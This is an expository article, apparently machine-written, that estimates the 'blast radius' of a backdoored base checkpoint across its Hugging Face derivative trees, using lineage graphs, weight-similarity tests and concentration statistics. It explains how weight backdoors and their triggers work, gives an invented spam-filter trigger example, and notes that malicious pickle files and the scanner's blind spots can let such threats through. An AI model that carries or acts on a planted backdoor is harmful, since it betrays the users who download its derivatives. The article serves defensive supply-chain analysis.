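# How far a backdoor in a base model could spread through its derivatives on Hugging Face

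## What a derivative tree is and what the blast radius counts

A model hub is a website where people publish trained machine-learning models for others to download. The largest public one is the Hugging Face Hub. Hugging Face, the company that runs it, says it hosts more than 2 million models and 1.5 million small applications called Spaces. Each model has its own repository, a folder that holds the model's files and the history of changes to them. The files that matter most here contain the weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input.

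Training a large model from scratch takes more computing power and data than most people have, so they start from weights that somebody else has published. These starting weights are called a base checkpoint, and a model made from another model is called a derivative. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. A base checkpoint and all its direct and indirect derivatives form a derivative tree.

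Language models can inherit vulnerabilities, biases or malicious components from earlier models, which is the reason Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025) give for mapping the hub in *HuggingGraph*. One such component is a backdoor, a behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The blast radius of a compromised checkpoint is the number of affected derivatives and applications downstream of it.

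### The four kinds of derivative

Uploaders declare a model's parent in its model card, the file that describes the model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four possible relations to the parent: fine-tune, adapter, quantization and merge. The Hub's software infers the relation unless the uploader states it. For tracing a backdoor, the main difference is whether the derivative contains its own full copy of the weights or fetches the base each time it runs.

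*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study that uses ancestry to predict the performance of language models, defines a fine-tune as a model with a single parent whose training continued on additional or specialized datasets. Training starts from the parent's weights and adjusts them, and the maker saves the result as a complete new set. The fine-tune then works without its parent, so it stays the same even if the parent's publisher repairs or deletes the original.

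To make an adapter, the maker freezes the parent's weights and trains a small number of extra ones. The adapter is much smaller than its parent. *PEFT checkpoint format*, part of the manual for Hugging Face's adapter library, lists the language model BERT at about 420 MB and one type of adapter for it at about 260 KB. The adapter file doesn't contain the base, but a configuration file next to it gives the base's name. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, when someone loads the adapter, the software reads that name, loads the base and applies the adapter to it. The configuration also has a field for a fixed revision of the base, but the field is empty in both of the manual's sample files. If no revision is given, the software ordinarily loads the current version under that name, so an adapter can start to behave differently even though its own files haven't changed.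 Some makers merge the adapter into the base and publish the combined weights. The result is a full copy, which for our purposes behaves like a fine-tune.

A quantization is a copy of a model at lower numerical precision. Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts* explains the usual conversion from 32-bit decimals to 8-bit whole numbers, which makes the model about four times smaller. In the simplest version the software divides each weight *x* by a scale *S* and rounds:

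*q* = round(*x* / *S*)

If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, then *S* is 1/127. A weight of 0.3 becomes 38, and multiplying 38 by *S* gives 0.2992. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly but removes none.

Quantizations shared on the Hub are full copies too. Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains that the popular GGUF format packs a model's description and all its weights into a single file. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them to the original, which is why they appear as separate models. Users can also quantize a base on their own machine while loading it, but this leaves no trace on the Hub, and they are simply users of the base.

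A merge combines the weights of two or more models, typically by averaging their corresponding values, and the maker saves the result as a complete new set of weights. The merged model's card lists several parents. Because a merged model can descend from two base checkpoints, a family that includes merges is strictly a directed graph, though people usually still call it a tree.

Rahman and colleagues' graph, built from data of June 30, 2025, contains 115,211 fine-tunes, 98,143 quantizations, 79,254 adapters and 13,028 merges. The adapters, roughly a quarter of these derivatives, need their base model loaded to run, while the rest carry their own weights. The mix varies by field. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that most generative models rely on adapters, while classification models almost always use full fine-tuning. Quantization is common among language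 models, but the same study found it in fewer than 0.15% of vision models.

### The granite-3.1 tree

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the Hub. One of the smaller trees they mapped starts from ibm-granite/granite-3.1, a language model from IBM. It contains 147 models, the base and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. The base has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own when the data was collected.

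The other 128 derivatives, 88% of the total, all descend from the base through one of those two fine-tunes. A person who checked only the models that name IBM's checkpoint as their parent would find 18 and miss the 128. If a backdoor in the base did not survive the training that produced the two fine-tunes, most of the derivatives would not carry it, even if it survived in all 13 quantizations.

This shape is typical in that long lines of descent run mainly through fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues report that adapters and quantizations are far less likely than fine-tunes to have derivatives of their own. Merges are much rarer, and the granite tree has none. Other trees on the Hub are considerably larger.

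The researchers counted only relationships declared on the Hub, so the tree omits undeclared ones. They also treated each published size of a model as its own base, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, which are from the same series but have different numbers of weights, belong to separate families. This is the right convention for a backdoor, at least as a start, because tampering with the published weights of one size doesn't change the weights of the other.

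### Backdoor, trigger and attack success rate

Suppose an attacker alters the weights of a spam filter, a model that labels messages "spam" or "not spam". The altered filter labels any message containing the trigger phrase "cobalt heron" as "not spam". It works as well as before on ordinary mail, so a routine accuracy test turns up nothing unusual.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model produces the output the attacker intended. To measure it here, a tester collects 1,000 spam messages, inserts the phrase into each and counts how many the filter lets through. If 940 get through, the rate is 94%. The tester uses only spam because the filter would label legitimate mail "not spam" anyway, which would inflate the rate. The tester can also run the same 1,000 messages without the phrase to find the filter's ordinary error rate. If 30 get through,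 that rate is 3%, and a derivative that scores about 3% with the trigger has no working backdoor.

The measurement requires knowing the trigger. Once a real backdoor is discovered, a tester can try its trigger on each derivative. A hypothetical backdoor has no trigger to test, so any estimate must rely on survival rates from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

### Weight backdoors and malicious files

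A model file can also carry conventional malware. Pickle, long the default format for weights in the PyTorch framework, stores data as instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that these instructions can include arbitrary code, so opening a malicious pickle file may run an attacker's program. The problem is old, but *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes pickle files as a persisting danger and says that people who download public models have little protection against them.

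Converting a model from pickle to safetensors, a newer format designed as a safe alternative, removes malicious code hidden in the file but should leave a backdoor in the weights intact. Hugging Face notes that files in the two formats store the same set of weights and are interchangeable, and a weight backdoor exists only in the values of those weights. The Hub's pickle scanner also misses this kind of backdoor. Hugging Face says the scanner lists the outside functions a pickle file would call, without running the file, and a weight backdoor calls none.

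The two threats also spread differently. Someone who fine-tunes, quantizes or merges a model normally saves the result in a new file, which does not contain the attacker's code. The code would still run for users of an adapter, because they load the base model's own file. The threats overlap in one case. Code that runs on loading could alter the weights in memory, and if the user then saved the model in a safe format, the altered weights would persist. The blast radius covers this case because the result is a weight backdoor.

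### Four counts

People who discuss the reach of a compromised checkpoint can mean any of four quantities:

- Recorded derivatives are the models whose cards lead back to the checkpoint, directly or through other models.
- Exposed derivatives are the models whose weights come from the compromised version of the checkpoint, directly or through other models, or that load that version at run time.
- Affected derivatives are the exposed ones in which the backdoor still works above a stated attack success rate.
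- Applications are the products, services and demos that run the checkpoint or any of its derivatives.

A search of the Hub gives the first of these. Rahman and colleagues follow the declared links forward from a model to everything reachable from it, and they describe the result only as a way to locate models that "might" share a vulnerability.

An invented example with a tree of five models shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose an attacker replaces base checkpoint B with a backdoored version on March 1. B has four derivatives, all properly declared, and a model counts as affected if its attack success rate is at least 50%.

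| Model | How it came about | Recorded | Exposed | Attack success rate | Affected | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Base checkpoint, compromised on March 1 | (source) | (source) | 95% | (source) | 1 |
| F | Fine-tune of B from February | yes | no | 3% | no | 2 |
| A | Adapter from February that loads the current B | yes | yes | 94% | yes | 1 |
| Q | Quantization of B from April | yes | yes | 92% | yes | 2 |
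| M | Merge of B with an unrelated model, from April | yes | yes | 20% | no | 1 |
| Total | Derivatives only, except for applications | 4 | 3 | | 2 | 7 |

F and A date from February, before the attack. F is safe because it holds its own copy of the clean weights, but A fetches B anew each time and so picks up the backdoor. M includes the compromised weights, but averaging them with another model's weakened the backdoor below the threshold. Seven applications run some member of the family, and four of them run a model with a working backdoor: the one that uses B directly, the one on A and the two on Q. The blast radius is therefore two derivatives (A and Q) and four applications. These numbers are better reported separately, since adding them would mix different kinds of things.

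Small changes in the threshold or the records alter these figures. With a threshold of 10%, M would count as affected, and the blast radius would be three derivatives and five applications. If the uploader of Q had left the parent's name off the card, the recorded count would fall to three and match the exposed count, but only by coincidence, because the recorded list would include the clean model F and omit Q, which is not clean. The recorded count is therefore not a safe upper limit on the other counts, since it can include models that predate the attack and miss models that nobody declared.

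The blast radius is also conditional on a particular checkpoint being compromised. It counts the derivatives that would be affected but doesn't measure how likely the compromise is, which depends on factors such as who can change the files in the repository and how well they guard their accounts. Suppose compromising one checkpoint would affect 2,000 derivatives and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, while compromising another would affect 100 and has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of affected derivatives per year is 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second is the bigger expected problem even though its worst case is far less severe.

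## Rebuilding the tree below a suspect checkpoint

An investigator can count the recorded derivatives of a suspect checkpoint by joining all the parent links declared on the Hub into a graph and listing every model downstream of the suspect. Many derivatives have no declared parent, so the investigator then has to estimate how many are missing from the list, or look for them by comparing weights.

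### From a snapshot to a list of descendants

The investigator first needs a snapshot, a copy of the metadata of every public model on one date. People add and delete thousands of models a day, so any count needs a date. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,817,398 models in a snapshot from June 25, 2025. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the total at 2.9 million in July 2026, about a million more. Ready-made snapshots also exist, such as hub-stats, a public dataset of Hub metadata used in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*.

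The next step is to read the parent's name from the base_model tag on each model's card, along with the relation type. Chen and colleagues counted adapters as fine-tunes, but for a backdoor it's better to keep the two separate, because an adapter loads its base each time it runs. Some relation types are wrong. The model mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B is a format conversion of Qwen3-0.6B, but is listed on its card as a fine-tune because the Hub has no relation type for conversions. Further training might weaken a backdoor but a conversion should not, so using this label would later lead us to underestimate the backdoor's chance of surviving. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that some quantized models lack the quantization tag and some unquantized models have it, and recommends checking the number format of the stored weights instead.

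Each tag then becomes an arrow from parent to child. A merge gets an arrow from every parent it declares, and the investigator keeps them all because one compromised parent is enough to expose the merge. Chen and colleagues found a merge with 65 declared parents and a quantized copy of it that also lists 65. The copy's uploader apparently repeated the merge's list instead of naming the merge. This kind of error places a model one generation too high in the tree but keeps it in the right family.

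Once the graph is built, the investigator runs a breadth-first search from the suspect checkpoint. The software lists the suspect's children, then their children, and continues until a round finds no new models. It records each model it finds and skips any that come up again. Suppose base checkpoint B has two fine-tunes, F and G. Somebody merges F and G into M, and somebody else quantizes M to make Q.

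| Round | Arrows followed | New models | Descendants so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B → F, B → G | F, G | 2 |
| 2 | F → M, G → M | M | 3 |
| 3 | M → Q | Q | 4 |

B has four descendants. If the software didn't record which models it had already found, it would count M and Q twice, once through F and once through G, and report six. The difference is large on the real Hub, where Chen and colleagues counted 1,008,871 chains of descent among 566,022 linked models.

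The record also stops the search from looping endlessly. A model can't be its own ancestor, so if models form a loop, at least one link is wrong. Rahman and colleagues found 591 groups in their graph in which every node can be reached from every other. The groups contain 5,047 nodes, though the largest consists entirely of datasets.

Some duplicates are separate repositories, because people download a popular base and upload it again under their own name. These copies contain the same weights, so they all count as exposed models, but a tester who knows the trigger needs to try it on only one of them. Deleted parents leave gaps in the tree. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* identified 33,870 source models, of which 1,612 no longer existed. One of these, runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5, still had 3,038 references to it, and the researchers put it back into the graph by hand,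 which kept its children connected to the rest of the family.

### Two graphs of the same hub

Rahman and colleagues followed roughly this procedure. Their graph of June 30, 2025 has 402,654 nodes, of which 334,020 are models and 68,634 are datasets. Its 462,524 links include arrows from each dataset to the models trained on it.

The researchers took most of their metadata from the Hub's API and filled gaps in two ways. First, they read model names off the Hub's listing pages, such as the one showing every model fine-tuned from Meta-Llama-3-8B, and repeated this for each model they found. Second, where a model card had no structured data, they ran software that picks out names in text and looked for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". They don't report how many links each technique added or how often the links from card text are correct.

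Chen and colleagues' snapshot is only five days older, but the two graphs differ widely.

| | Rahman and colleagues, June 30, 2025 | Chen and colleagues, June 25, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes and adapters | 194,465 | 427,475 |
| Quantizations | 98,143 | 100,564 |
| Merges | 13,028 | 12,799 |
| All derived models | 305,636 | 540,838 |

The counts of quantizations and merges nearly agree, and almost all of the gap is in fine-tunes and adapters. A limit on the number of search results may be the cause. No node in Rahman and colleagues' graph has more than 1,093 outgoing links, while Chen and colleagues count 32,497 direct derivatives of one small language model, Qwen1.5-0.5B. The node with 1,093 links has exactly 300 fine-tunes, 300 adapters and 300 merges, which suggests the collection stopped at 300 results per relation type. Rahman and colleagues mention no such limit, so this is a guess,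 but a limit like this would remove most links from the most popular parents.

The graph records that node as a dataset called Mistral-v0.1, and other entries among the ten most used datasets also have the names of well-known language models, such as TinyLlama-1.1B-v1.0. If some of these are really models, an investigator who excludes datasets will lose part of the tree.

These differences affect the count for a single checkpoint. A forward search from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B reaches 7,544 models in Rahman and colleagues' graph, while the family has 13,725 in Chen and colleagues' data. Anyone who collects links from listing pages should compare the number of names collected with the total that the Hub reports for that page.

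Rahman and colleagues divide the 7,544 models into 1,710 fine-tunes, 1,542 adapters, 3,473 quantizations and 1,693 merges, which add up to 8,418. Some models presumably appear under more than one type, so the total has to come from a list of distinct models rather than from adding up the types.

### Why a connected component is too large

Rahman and colleagues also report that the largest connected component of their graph holds 247,244 nodes, or 61.4% of the total. Any node in this component can be reached from any other if the direction of the arrows is ignored, and the component includes datasets, so its size doesn't measure the reach of the most influential base checkpoint.

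In the earlier example, suppose M has a third parent, X, and that X and Y are both fine-tunes of another base, C. Suppose also that F and an unrelated model, Z, were both trained on dataset D. All ten nodes (B, F, G, M, Q, X, C, Y, D and Z) now belong to one component, but B still has only four descendants. A backdoor in B can't travel up from M to X or through D to Z.

The real component includes Gemma-2B, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which different organisations trained separately. A backdoor in GPT-2's weights would not reach Gemma-2B, however many merges and datasets connect their families. The largest forward search in the same graph found 7,544 models below Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the number of nodes in the component.

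### How many links are missing

Published figures for the share of documented models look contradictory. Rahman and colleagues write that only 50,156 of 1.8 million models (2.79%) provide a model tree. Chen and colleagues find that 566,022 models (31%) have a dependency relation.

The two figures probably measure different things. Chen and colleagues count every model that has a declared parent or at least one child. Rahman and colleagues don't define "model tree", but their graph contains 305,636 derivatives, about 17% of all models on the Hub. Their 2.79% is therefore unlikely to be the share with a known parent. It is close to the share of models that have children, which is 2.7% (49,648 models) in Chen and colleagues' data. The share that declare a parent is the useful figure for estimating missing links. Chen and colleagues find 540,838 such models, just under 30%, and *We Should Chart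 an Atlas of All the World's Models* also reports less than 30%.

A model without a declared parent may be an original or an undeclared derivative. To find out how common each is, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 378 of the 24,686 text-generation models in the top tenth by downloads. Two of the researchers independently looked up each model's origin in developers' websites and code repositories, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.921, where 1 is perfect agreement.

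Of the 378 models, 177 declared a parent, and 172 of those declarations were correct. The precision, the share of declared links that are right, is 172/177, or 97%. The other 201 models declared none, but 79 were derivatives. The recall, the share of true links that were declared, is 172/(172 + 79), or 69%.

These two numbers give a correction for the recorded count. Multiplying the declared links by precision removes the wrong ones, and dividing by recall adds the missing ones:

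true links ≈ declared links × precision / recall = declared links × 0.97 / 0.69 ≈ declared links × 1.41

A checkpoint with 1,000 recorded direct derivatives would actually have about 1,410. The unrounded counts give a ratio of 251/177, or 1.42. Sampling error alone gives the ratio a range of roughly 1.3 to 1.55, by the usual approximation for a sample of this size.

It is less clear that the factor of 1.41 applies beyond the popular models from which the sample was drawn. Applied to the whole Hub, it raises the count of derived models from 540,838 to about 763,000. But 79 of the 201 sampled models without a declared parent (39%) were derivatives. If the same share held for the Hub's 1.28 million undeclared models, there would be about 500,000 more derivatives, which would bring the total to over a million and the factor to 1.9. The two estimates differ because 47% of the popular models declare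 a parent, compared with 30% of all models.

Obscure models could push the correction factor in either direction. Their makers may document them less carefully, which would raise it. But Rahman and colleagues found that nearly 400,000 repositories are empty, and these would lower it because they can't be derivatives of anything. Merges may need less correction than other types, since *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* notes that popular merging tools usually write the parents into the model card. A factor for one family is also safer when it comes from a sample of that family.

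The 1.41 correction applies to single links, but a search follows chains of them. Google's gemma-2b-it doesn't declare the base model it was fine-tuned from, so a search from that base misses gemma-2b-it and every descendant connected only through it. If each link had an independent 68.5% chance of being declared, a search would find 47% of the models two links below the suspect and 32% of those three links below.

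In practice the loss is probably smaller, because many cards name an earlier ancestor instead of the direct parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) examined more than 800,000 model cards and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. Often they named only the root of the family. Such a card keeps the model in the list of descendants even if the links in between are missing, but it omits the intermediate training that might have weakened a backdoor.

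The remedy that takes the least work is to start by repairing the links with the most models below them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that inspecting the 800 largest groups of connected models by hand and filling in missing parents joined several large groups together.

### Recovering parentage from weights

When a model card doesn't name a parent, the weights can still show where the model came from. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, whereas two models each trained from random starting values end up with very different weights, even if they have the same architecture.

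Horwitz and colleagues used this to rebuild whole trees. They measured the distance between models *u* and *v* by comparing the weights layer by layer and averaging over the *L* layers:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = (1/*L*) × Σ ‖*u*ₗ − *v*ₗ‖

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links between two models. But the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. The method inferred that from kurtosis, a statistic that rises when more weights lie far from the average. Kurtosis tended to rise during general pre-training and fall during fine-tuning, so the parent in a linked pair of fine-tunes is probably the one with higher kurtosis. An algorithm then chose the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that went against the direction kurtosis suggested.

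The method recovered 83% to 100% of the links, including their direction, in four collections of 105 image models each. In a timing test with 10,000 models, computing the distances took about five minutes on an ordinary processor and sorting the models into families took another four and a half. But the researchers had trained the four collections themselves, and the method assumes that each model has one parent and that the investigator knows whether its most recent training was general or specialised.

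On real models the results were much worse. Later work by some of the same researchers, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, tested the method on three families from the Hub, where it recovered 33%, 19% and 51% of the links. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* proposes a procedure that also uses what is known about how people upload models:

1. Take the weights of 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model and compute the distance between every pair of models.
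2. Sort the models into families by distance.
3. Put each family in order of upload time and treat the oldest model as the root. Among more than 400,000 documented links, the parent was older than the child in 99.73% of cases.
4. Treat exact copies and quantizations as models without children. This is true of 99.41% of quantizations on the Hub, and it prevents the software from confusing a copy with the original.
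5. Where a merge's card lists its parents, use that list.
6. For every other model, examine its five nearest neighbours. If closeness in weights goes with closeness in time, the models are probably successive saves from one training run, and the parent is the nearest earlier model. Otherwise they are probably variants of one parent, and the oldest neighbour is the best guess.

This procedure recovered 79% of the links in the Qwen2.5-0.5B family, 80% in Llama-3.2-1B and 85% in Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator. The rule about quantizations made the largest difference. Without it, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 37%.

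The tests were easier than a real investigation in some respects. The researchers kept at most three childless models per parent, and they gave the software the parents of merged models wherever the model cards listed them. They could only check the results against declared links, so the accuracy for models whose uploaders declared nothing is unknown.

An error rate of about one link in five matters less if the suspect checkpoint is the root of the family, because a model attached to the wrong parent still descends from the root and stays on the list of exposed candidates. These errors are a bigger problem if the suspect is partway down the tree, or if the next step is to discount particular links.

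Once it has the distances, the software can rebuild a graph of several thousand models in seconds. Computing the distances is the slow part, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The 1.25 million models without declared links in Chen and colleagues' snapshot would form nearly 800 billion pairs. An investigator with one suspect only needs to compare each of these models with the suspect.

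### Testing one pair at a time

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool for such comparisons. It reads only the weights at fixed positions in a model's files, so for a model with 7 billion weights it downloads about 100 to 300 MB instead of the full 15 GB. This takes around two minutes and doesn't require a graphics processor. It then compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models and gives a probability that the model descends from one of them. In one case, it gave a quantized copy of Mistral-7B a similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

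The tool was tested on 15 Hub models whose makers had documented the parentage elsewhere. Thirteen had a parent among the eight candidates, and the tool identified the right one every time. It produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated bases.

The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge. Because merging averages the parents' weights, the sample from a merge is approximately a weighted average of the parents' samples:

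*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + …, where *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … = 1

Here *y* is the sample from the merge, each *x* is a sample from a parent, and each *a* is that parent's share. The software finds the shares that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. This method could identify parents that a merge's model card leaves out, if the investigator already has samples from the likely candidates.

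Simple distances can fail if somebody has disguised a model. Reordering its neurons, for example, changes the position of the weights without changing the model's output. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a test that isn't affected by this. In most modern language models, each block of the network adds a correction to the signal that passes through it. The test multiplies together the weight matrices that produce this correction, which gives a matrix *M* with *d* rows. Part of *M* looks alike in all trained networks of this kind, so the test subtracts it:

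*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) × *I*

The trace tr(*M*) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of *M*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The test then compares the remainders *R* from the two models. The average similarity is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Thakur and Khoury report an AUROC of 1.0 on two sets of small models, meaning every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The larger kind of model had only about 30 million weights. The test also correctly classified ten public models, three of them descendants of LLaMA-2 and seven trained separately. It ran 76 times faster than the nearest method that could also handle disguised weights. However, it works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width, and it doesn't show which model is the parent.

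*Who Built This Model?* (2026) presents a test that distinguishes models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series. This matters here because releases in a series need not share weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) checks whether the changes in a model's knowledge fit the changes in its weights, and covers classifiers and image generators as well as language models.

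None of these results shows that a scan of the whole Hub would be reliable. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%, which would mean about 35,000 false matches across the 1.25 million unlinked models. The investigator would have to check matches against other evidence, such as upload dates and model card text, before adding them to the tree. Computing time is a smaller problem. At two minutes per model, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool would take nearly five years to scan all the unlinked models on one computer, or about 17 days on 100 computers, and less in practice because many of the repositories are empty or have the wrong architecture.

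## How strongly derivatives concentrate on a few base models

Most base models on the Hub have only a handful of derivatives, while a few have tens of thousands. A backdoor in a randomly chosen base model would therefore usually reach few other models, and any estimate of its spread depends mainly on whether the suspected model is one of those few with tens of thousands of derivatives.

The out-degree of a model is the number of models made directly from it. The depth of a tree is the number of links in its longest chain of descent. In the earlier search example, where B leads through F and G to M and then to Q, B has an out-degree of 2 and its tree has a depth of 3. Concentration is usually given as a top-*k* share, the fraction of models that belong to the *k* largest trees:

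top-*k* share = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ) / *N*

Here *n*₁ is the number of models in the largest tree, *n*₂ the number in the second largest, and so on, and *N* is the number of models in the whole collection. The share depends on whether *N* includes the roughly 69% of models on the Hub that have no declared relatives. Leaving them out makes the share more than three times as large.

### The 161 roots in LLMSCBench

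*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 root models account for 98,436 of the 109,211 models in its dataset, LLMSCBench. That is 90.1% of the dataset, not of the whole Hub. Each of the 161 has a "subtree width" above 100, which apparently means more than 100 descendants, and 26 have a width above 1,000.

To build this dataset, the researchers started with 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face. Of these, 2,008 named the models they use, which gave 2,975 models. A crawler then followed fine-tuning links in both directions from each of those models and added another 106,236. A model with no fine-tuning links could therefore enter the dataset only if one of the applications used it.

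This way of sampling raises the share of models that the roots account for. Suppose a hub has one tree of 100 models and 900 models without relatives. A crawler that starts at the root of the tree finds only those 100 models, so one root accounts for 100% of the sample but only 10% of the hub. The crawler found about 97% of the models in LLMSCBench by following links. The 98,436 models below the 161 roots are about 5.4% of the 1.82 million models that Chen and colleagues counted on the Hub at around the same time.

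The sample also misses many of the models in the large trees. Chen and colleagues found 117 trees with more than 1,000 models, and their four largest trees hold more models than all of LLMSCBench. One likely reason is that the crawler followed fine-tuning links, while many derivatives are adapters or quantizations. The 90.1% figure therefore supports only the claim that nearly all models related by fine-tuning to one an application uses belong to a small number of large trees.

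### The largest trees on the whole Hub

Chen and colleagues' snapshot of June 25, 2025 covers every public model, so it doesn't have this bias. It contains 25,184 trees, of which 80% have five models or fewer and 88% have ten or fewer. The ten largest look like this:

| Root | Models in tree | Direct derivatives | Indirect share of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,554 | 32,497 | 0.2% |
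| FLUX.1-dev | 32,325 | 32,173 | 0.5% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,617 | 30,580 | 0.1% |
| gemma-2b | 23,872 | 23,792 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13,725 | at most 3,997 | at least 71% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 11,187 | at most 3,997 | at least 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,932 | at most 3,997 | at least 60% |
| gemma-7b | 9,871 | 9,569 | 3% |
| distilbert-base-uncased | 9,510 | 9,205 | 3% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 9,261 | at most 3,997 | at least 57% |

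The last column is the number of models in the tree minus the number of direct derivatives. Chen and colleagues list direct derivative counts only for the ten models with the most. The tenth has 3,997, so any root not on their list has at most that many.

The ten trees contain 182,854 models, which is 32% of the models with a declared relative but only 10% of all models on the Hub. (The paper's total, 173,593, leaves out the tenth tree.) The largest tree contains 5.8% of the models with a declared relative and 1.8% of all models.

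Even these shares are upper limits, because a merge can belong to several trees. The 25,184 trees average 29 models each, which gives a total of about 730,000, but there are only 566,022 linked models, so some are counted more than once.

Direct derivatives are about as concentrated as whole trees. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B is the declared parent of about 6% of all derived models. The ten models with the most direct derivatives have 162,012 between them, or about 30% of all derived models, ignoring the double counting of merges. These ten include six of the roots in the table, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, with 8,266 direct derivatives, and the older language model BERT, with 5,483.

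### Two different leaders and a possible case of automated uploads

In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, rather than Qwen1.5-0.5B, probably because their snapshot is later than Chen and colleagues'. On June 25, Qwen1.5-0.5B led by 324 direct derivatives. Over the next week, the FLUX.1-dev tree grew by 471 models and the Qwen tree by 6, enough to put FLUX.1-dev ahead. Laufer and colleagues' dataset has 1.86 million models, about 43,000 more than Chen and colleagues'. The Hub was growing by about 21,000 models a week, so the larger dataset was probably collected about two weeks later, after FLUX.1-dev had taken the lead.

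The Qwen tree grew only from 32,535 models on March 12, 2025 to 32,560 on July 2, while the FLUX.1-dev tree gained about 10,000. The trees of Qwen1.5-1.8B and of gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, shrank slightly. If thousands of developers had independently chosen to build on these three models, new derivatives would probably have kept appearing for longer. Instead, the uploads stopped almost completely and hardly anyone built on them, so they look more like the output of a script or an automated training service.

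Download figures also suggest that Qwen1.5-0.5B's derivative count overstates how much people use it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, lists the ten most downloaded models with fewer than 1 billion weights in the second quarter of 2026. The list includes four Qwen models but not Qwen1.5-0.5B.

The evidence for automation is circumstantial, because neither study reports who uploaded the derivatives. Chen and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-0.5B's popularity to its small size and strong general abilities. A lack of indirect derivatives doesn't by itself show automation, since FLUX.1-dev has almost none and its tree was growing quickly.

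An investigator could group the derivatives by account and upload time to check whether a few accounts uploaded most of them. If so, the number of distinct accounts would be a better guide to the model tree's importance than the number of models. Automatically uploaded derivatives would still be exposed to a backdoor in the base model, but they might have almost no users.

### The mix of derivatives

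In Chen and colleagues' snapshot, 79% of derived models are fine-tunes or adapters, 19% are quantizations and 2% are merges. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links to fine-tunes alone. Subtracting these from the combined 427,475 fine-tunes and adapters gives a rough estimate of 236,000 adapters, or 44% of all derived models. The adapter share was only about a quarter in Rahman and colleagues' graph, perhaps because of the apparent limit on search results. This share matters because a base model that is compromised later can still affect existing adapters.

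Most models in the FLUX.1-dev tree seem to be adapters. In Chen and colleagues' data, fine-tunes and adapters together make up 89% of the tree, or about 28,600 models. Laufer and colleagues counted about 193 billion sets of three fine-tunes that share a parent. A parent with *n* fine-tunes contributes *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 such sets, so no parent in their data can have more than about 10,500 fine-tunes. If the two datasets are as similar as their dates suggest, at least 18,000 of the 28,600 models must be adapters.

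Other trees have a very different mix of derivatives. Almost all the derivatives of distilbert-base-uncased, a compact version of BERT, are fine-tunes or adapters. In the Meta-Llama-3-8B tree, 39% are quantizations and 13% are merges, while merges make up 18% of the Mistral-7B-v0.1 tree. The mix also varies by field. Where the model card states a task, 94% of merges and 93% of quantizations are language models, compared with 58% of fine-tunes and adapters. An estimate for one checkpoint should therefore use the mix in its own tree instead of the Hub-wide average.

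### How much of the reach is direct

Laufer and colleagues also counted longer chains of fine-tunes. Besides the 191,072 single links, they found 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three. They left out adapters, quantizations and merges, so each fine-tune has one parent. Each two-link chain therefore corresponds to one fine-tune whose parent is also a fine-tune, and each three-link chain to one whose parent and grandparent are both fine-tunes.

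Dividing the longer chains by the single links gives the average number of descendants within two generations:

(40,922 + 10,965) / 191,072 ≈ 0.27

The average fine-tune thus has 0.21 children and 0.06 grandchildren. The same counts show how the fine-tunes are spread over the generations:

| Generation below the root | Fine-tunes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 191,072 − 40,922 = 150,150 | 79% |
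| Second | 40,922 − 10,965 = 29,957 | 16% |
| Third or later | 10,965 | 6% |

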